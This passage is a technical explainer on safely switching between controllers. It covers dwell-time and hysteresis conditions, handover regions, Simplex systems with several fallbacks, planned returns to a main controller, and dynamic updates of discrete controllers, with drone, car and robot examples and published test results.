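where N₀ allows for a burst and τ_avg is the average dwell time. After N switches, V is at most μᴺ e^(−λT) times its starting value. Substituting the limit on N shows that V tends to zero if τ_avg > ln μ / λ, the same threshold as before.

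The two conditions are not interchangeable in general. A more detailed analysis of a particular system may show that a shorter minimum interval between switches is enough, but the same value may not be enough as an average. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) gives an example where it is not.

An average dwell time also allows a burst of switches, like the three that follow the start in the table. Such a burst would take the drone into a wall 3 m east of the marker before the error died away.

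### Switching only for a clearly better model

A supervisor that compares candidate models can also avoid rapid switching by using hysteresis, which means keeping the current model until a rival is better by a set factor. In the version that Hespanha and colleagues analyse, each candidate's score is its monitoring signal, the weighted sum of its past squared errors. The supervisor switches only when the current model's score is at least 1 + h times the lowest score. With h = 0.5 and a best rival score of 0.2, it waits until the current model's score reaches 0.3.

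Switching is guaranteed to stop if one candidate is exactly right, there is no noise or disturbance, and all scores start above zero. Hespanha and colleagues prove this by multiplying all scores by the same growing factor, which cancels the gradual forgetting of old errors without changing any comparison between them. Each score becomes a running total that never falls. After the supervisor selects a candidate, that candidate's total must grow by a factor of at least 1 + h before the supervisor can select it again. But the supervisor selects only the candidate with the lowest total, and the correct model's total never exceeds a fixed limit, so the supervisor can select each candidate only a limited number of times.

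For m candidates, the number of switches is at most

1 + m + m ln R / ln(1 + h)

where R is the ratio of the correct model's final total to the smallest starting total. With three candidates, h = 0.5 and R = 10, the limit is 21 switches.

Noise removes this limit, because even the correct model's total then keeps growing. Switching may continue forever, but its average dwell time is at least

ln(1 + h) / (2κm)

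where κ is the rate at which the scores forget old errors. Suppose a plant with three candidates needs an average of 1.4 s. If κ is 0.5 per second, the formula guarantees this only if the supervisor waits until a rival is 67 times better. If κ is 0.05 per second, a factor of 1.52 is enough, but an error from 10 s ago still has over a third of its original weight. Either setting makes the supervisor slow to leave a model that has just become wrong.

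The proof no longer establishes the average if the plant has fast dynamics that every candidate leaves out, such as those of the actuator in the Rohrs counterexample. Hespanha and colleagues still show that all signals stay bounded, but only if the starting state is within a given limit and the omitted effects are small enough.

### Waiting can be the more dangerous choice

A dwell time prevents too many switches, but it can also block one that the system urgently needs. Suppose a car at 20 m/s changed controllers 0.2 s ago and now detects that the road is wet. With a dwell time of 1.4 s, it has to keep using the refuted model for another 1.2 s and travels 24 m in that time. Hespanha and colleagues call this a major disadvantage of a fixed dwell time. Performance may become unacceptable before the next permitted switch, and the state of a nonlinear plant may even grow without limit in a finite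 time.

The usual proof also gives no reason to wait in this case, because it assumes that every controller stabilises the real plant, so that energy dissipates between switches. A controller designed for a refuted model may add energy instead.

Sensing and communication delays complicate the proof further, because the controller may switch later than the plant does. *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, by Vu and Morgansen, shows that switched linear systems can still be stable if the delays are below a known limit and the average dwell time is long enough.

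A sensible compromise is to let the system switch to its fallback at any moment, but return only after the fallback has been in control for a minimum time. If that time is 2.8 s, an emergency switch can follow immediately after a return, but no period of less than 2.8 s contains more than two switches. The average dwell time is then at least 1.4 s, as the drone requires.

### Handing over a state the next controller can handle

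A switch is safe only if the system's state at that moment lies in the next controller's recoverable region. This matters more for safety than the time since the last switch.

Morse describes a supervisor that uses this rule to improve performance step by step. Each controller has an admissible set, the set of states from which it would never violate a constraint. The controllers form a sequence in which those with larger admissible sets perform worse. The system starts with a controller whose set contains the current state and switches to a better-performing one as soon as the state enters that controller's set.

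For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 45 m from a stopped obstacle. One controller brakes gently at 2 m/s² and needs 100 m to stop, while another brakes at 5 m/s² and needs 40 m, so only the firmer one is admissible at first. After 36.7 m, the car has slowed to 5.8 m/s and has 8.3 m left, which is just enough for the gentle controller to take over. Since the supervisor only switches to controllers that perform better, it can't switch more times than there are controllers.

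The command may also jump at the switch. A controller that adds up past errors can accumulate a large command while idle, then send it to the actuators as soon as it takes over. Morse recommends a single controller with adjustable parameters instead of a bank of separate ones. If suitably designed, it keeps the command continuous when the parameters change. Resetting the new controller's memory at the switch can do the same. This "bumpless" transfer avoids jolting the actuators, but the system must still be in a state the new controller can handle.

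### Several fallbacks and a region built at runtime

A handover region has to hold for every condition the system might meet during recovery, which can make it very small. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by building the region during operation, for the conditions immediately ahead. It also gives a Simplex system several fallbacks instead of one.

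Their example is a parcel robot that must stay within 1 m of a path along a pavement. Whether a fallback can bring it back depends on its distance from the path, its heading, and how sharply the path bends. At design time, their software divides the possible bends into narrow ranges and the possible states into small cells. For each combination, it calculates everywhere the robot could go during a recovery of up to 3.5 s. A cell counts as safe if the robot always stays within the 1 m limit and ends in a small ellipse around the path where the fallback is stable for every bend.

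At runtime, the software estimates which bends lie ahead and keeps only the cells that are safe for all of them. This region is at least as large as one that has to cover every possible bend, and finding it is a quick lookup. Three rules then govern the switches:

- **From the main controller to a fallback:** the software predicts the state that a proposed action would produce. If that state is in some fallback's region, the action goes ahead and the software remembers that fallback. Otherwise, the remembered fallback takes over.
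- **Between fallbacks:** a fallback with a shorter maximum recovery time can take over once the predicted state is in its region. The list is finite and the software never moves back up it, so switching stops.
- **Back to the main controller:** this happens once the state is inside the small ellipse.

Jäger and colleagues argue that the return needs no dwell time, because the function that defines the ellipse acts as a common Lyapunov function there. Their argument is doubtful if the main controller is an unverified neural network, since nothing guarantees that the function falls while the network steers. The robot's safety after the return depends instead on the software continuing to check every action.

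The tests used two fallbacks, one with a wider region and one that moves faster, and a fault that reversed the main controller's steering for 3 s. In 1,000 simulated runs per setup, in which the robot moved as the model predicted, it never strayed more than 0.98 m. Using both fallbacks let the main controller drift an average of 0.44 m from the path before a fallback took over, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m when each fallback was used alone.

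The real robot did not match the model as well. In these simulations the software had looked only one control cycle (0.05 s) ahead, which was much too short for the real robot on circular tracks. The table gives total interventions / violations of the 1 m limit over three tracks.

| Look-ahead | Wider fallback alone | Faster fallback alone | Both, with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 16 / 10 | 20 / 9 | 12 / 8 |
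| 0.25 s | 24 / 13 | 18 / 14 | 16 / 9 |
| 0.5 s | 41 / 0 | 45 / 0 | 43 / 3 |
| 0.75 s | 25 / 0 | 21 / 0 | 24 / 0 |

With a look-ahead of 0.5 s, each fallback was safe alone, but when both were available the system exceeded the limit three times, by up to 11 cm. Jäger and colleagues trace these violations to switches to the faster fallback during a recovery. Three cases are few, but they are direct evidence that switching between two individually safe fallbacks can make the system unsafe when the plant differs from the model used to compute their regions.

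A look-ahead of 0.75 s prevented all violations in these tests, but Jäger and colleagues found it by trial and error, and the proof does not cover it. They suggest including wheel slip and actuator delay in the design-time calculation instead. The region also depends on the estimate of the bends ahead. Averaging over a long stretch of path filters out noise but can miss a sharp turn, and the software would then use a region that is too large.

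On an urban track, the system supervised a neural network that had learned from a human driver. With a look-ahead of 0.6 s, it intervened three times in three runs, not counting activations at the start and end, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path. The runtime checks took 0.03 ms on average and 4.1 ms at worst, within a 50 ms control cycle.

### Returning to normal operation

Switching back to the main controller is risky because the fallback may have hidden the original problem. For example, a car that drives slowly after sliding on a wet road brakes only gently, so the low grip goes undetected. If the software then returns to the main controller, the car may slide again at the next obstacle. The software needs to either test hard braking successfully before it switches back or keep using the lower braking limit.

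Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dynamic Simplex* that many Simplex systems avoid the difficulty by never switching back, which can delay or prevent the mission. They propose a quick decision for the switch to the fallback and a slower, more careful one for the return. There is time for the slower decision because the fallback is already in control.

Their planner simulates many possible futures over the next three stretches of road, with changes in weather, traffic, sensor faults and alarms. It compares staying with the fallback against returning, and scores each future by

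speed − collision risk − 0.5 × switching penalty

with speed and risk on comparable scales. The penalty grows with the number of switches already made, and it applies only to returns, so it never discourages an emergency switch. Fixed rules also forbid a return at intersections, in roundabouts and during lane changes.

Luo and colleagues tested the planner in the driving simulator CARLA on four tracks, with 30 runs per track. They repeated the tests with the centre camera failing permanently at a random moment. The table shows how many of the 120 runs each design failed to finish.

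| Design | Cameras working | Centre camera fails |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller only | 32 | 72 |
| Fallback only | 30 | 30 |
| Simplex without return | 31 | 31 |
| Return whenever the next step looks better | 3 | 33 |
| Return decided by the planner | 1 | 6 |

With working cameras, the planner also made fewer returns than the short-sighted rule on every track. On one track, for example, it made 2.4 per run instead of 4.5. After a camera failure, it made slightly more returns than the rule on two tracks, so its advantage comes from choosing better moments to switch, and only partly from switching less often.

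The results are strong evidence for looking ahead before returning control to the main controller, but the system was not verified. The fallback was the simulator's autopilot, which failed all 30 runs on one track. A neural network trained on earlier drives estimated the collision risk, so a change in conditions that makes the main controller unsafe could also make this estimate wrong.

### Replacing a discrete controller during a task

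A controller derived from a logical specification has obligations instead of a Lyapunov function, and some may be unfinished when a new specification arrives. The software then has to decide which requirements apply during the change.

For some changes, preparation makes this quick. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) computes a controller for each basic safety rule at design time. Each controller permits as many actions as possible. When the set of active rules changes, the software permits only actions that all the corresponding controllers allow, then removes those that lead to a dead end. This last step is necessary because rules that can each be satisfied alone may be impossible to satisfy together. If one rule closes the left exit of a corridor and another closes the right one, the robot must not enter. A robot already inside when the second rule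 takes effect is outside the new controller's region, however quickly that controller is computed.

Dynamic controller update deals with the transition itself. Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues, in *Assured and Correct Dynamic Update of Controllers*, and the later article *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (2020) use synthesis to derive a controller that brings the system to a state in which the change can safely happen, and then makes it. The method marks four events:

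- **hotSwap:** the new controller replaces the old one in the software. It can come at any time, so the new controller must be able to continue from any state the old one could have reached.
- **stopOld:** the old specification stops applying.
- **startNew:** the new specification starts to apply.
- **reconfig:** the system changes its equipment or its description of the environment, for example by loading a new sensor module.

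The new controller has to keep the old safety rules until stopOld and obey the new specification from startNew onwards. After hotSwap, the other three events must all eventually happen. A transition requirement Θ, which the engineer writes, covers the period in between. The default is

□(¬OldStopped ∨ NewStarted)

This means that the old specification may lapse only once the new one applies, so at least one of them is always in force.

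*Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel, 2021) applies the method to drones. In one example, a delivery drone is carrying two packages and plans to deliver both at the next stop and collect another there. It then receives a new mission that forbids carrying three packages at once and requires the two on board to be taken elsewhere. If the drone switched immediately, it would have to keep both packages and could not collect the third without breaking the limit. The new controller therefore finishes the stop under the old rules before switching to the new mission.

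The default requirement sometimes has no solution. Suppose a drone patrols the left side of an area and must stay out of the right side, and the new mission reverses the two. Wherever the drone is, it breaks one of the missions, so it can never satisfy both at the moment of the change. Removing the transition requirement would make the problem solvable, but the drone could then do anything between stopOld and startNew. Zudaire and colleagues instead allow a gap between the missions and restrict what may happen in it:

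□(OldStopped → ((At4 ∨ At5) W NewStarted))

Here At4 and At5 stand for two cells at the bottom of the map. W means "until" but does not require the new mission to start; another condition ensures that it does. The drone must therefore cross from one side to the other along the bottom edge.

They flew a version of this mission with a small real drone over 163 cells. Synthesising the original controller took 0.5 s, and the update took 7.4 s on a laptop on the ground. Updates took between 1.8 and 36.8 s in three other missions, which were partly simulated. The drone can continue its old mission in the meantime, because the update works from any state of that mission.

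This works well when the goals change but the old model still holds. When the model has failed, the old controller may be unsafe during those seconds, and the update's proof assumes that the drone behaves as the old model predicts until reconfiguration. Zudaire and colleagues include a preset fallback for events that the current controller is not designed to handle. In one simulation, a drone used its battery faster than planned, and an operator halved the area it had to map. The update then took 1.8 s, which was harmless because the drone was still flying safely.

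The switch can also leave tasks unfinished. Zudaire and colleagues extend the method to missions with recurring goals, and by default the drone's old delivery obligations end as soon as the new controller takes over. Requiring the drone to complete them first could prevent it from aborting a delivery when it has to. An engineer who wants a package delivered before the switch must add that requirement to Θ.

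### Guarantees during the transition

The table compares what each method guarantees while the system changes controllers.

| Method | Guarantee during the transition | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Common Lyapunov function | Stability under any sequence of switches | The function falls under every controller on the real plant |
| Dwell time or average dwell time | Errors eventually die away, but may grow first | Every controller is stable on the real plant; λ and μ are known |
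| Hysteresis | Switching stops after a finite time, or stays slow on average if there is noise | One candidate matches the plant; noise is bounded |
| Handover region | The next controller can keep the system in the safe set | The state estimate and the next controller's model are correct |
| Multi-candidate Simplex | Some fallback can always bring the system back | The plant follows the model; the software knows the conditions ahead |
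| Planned return | None; fewer unfinished runs in simulation | The simulated futures and risk estimates are realistic |
| Dynamic controller update | Old safety rules until stopOld, Θ throughout, and the new specification from startNew | Both environment descriptions are correct; the problem has a solution; the system is safe during synthesis |
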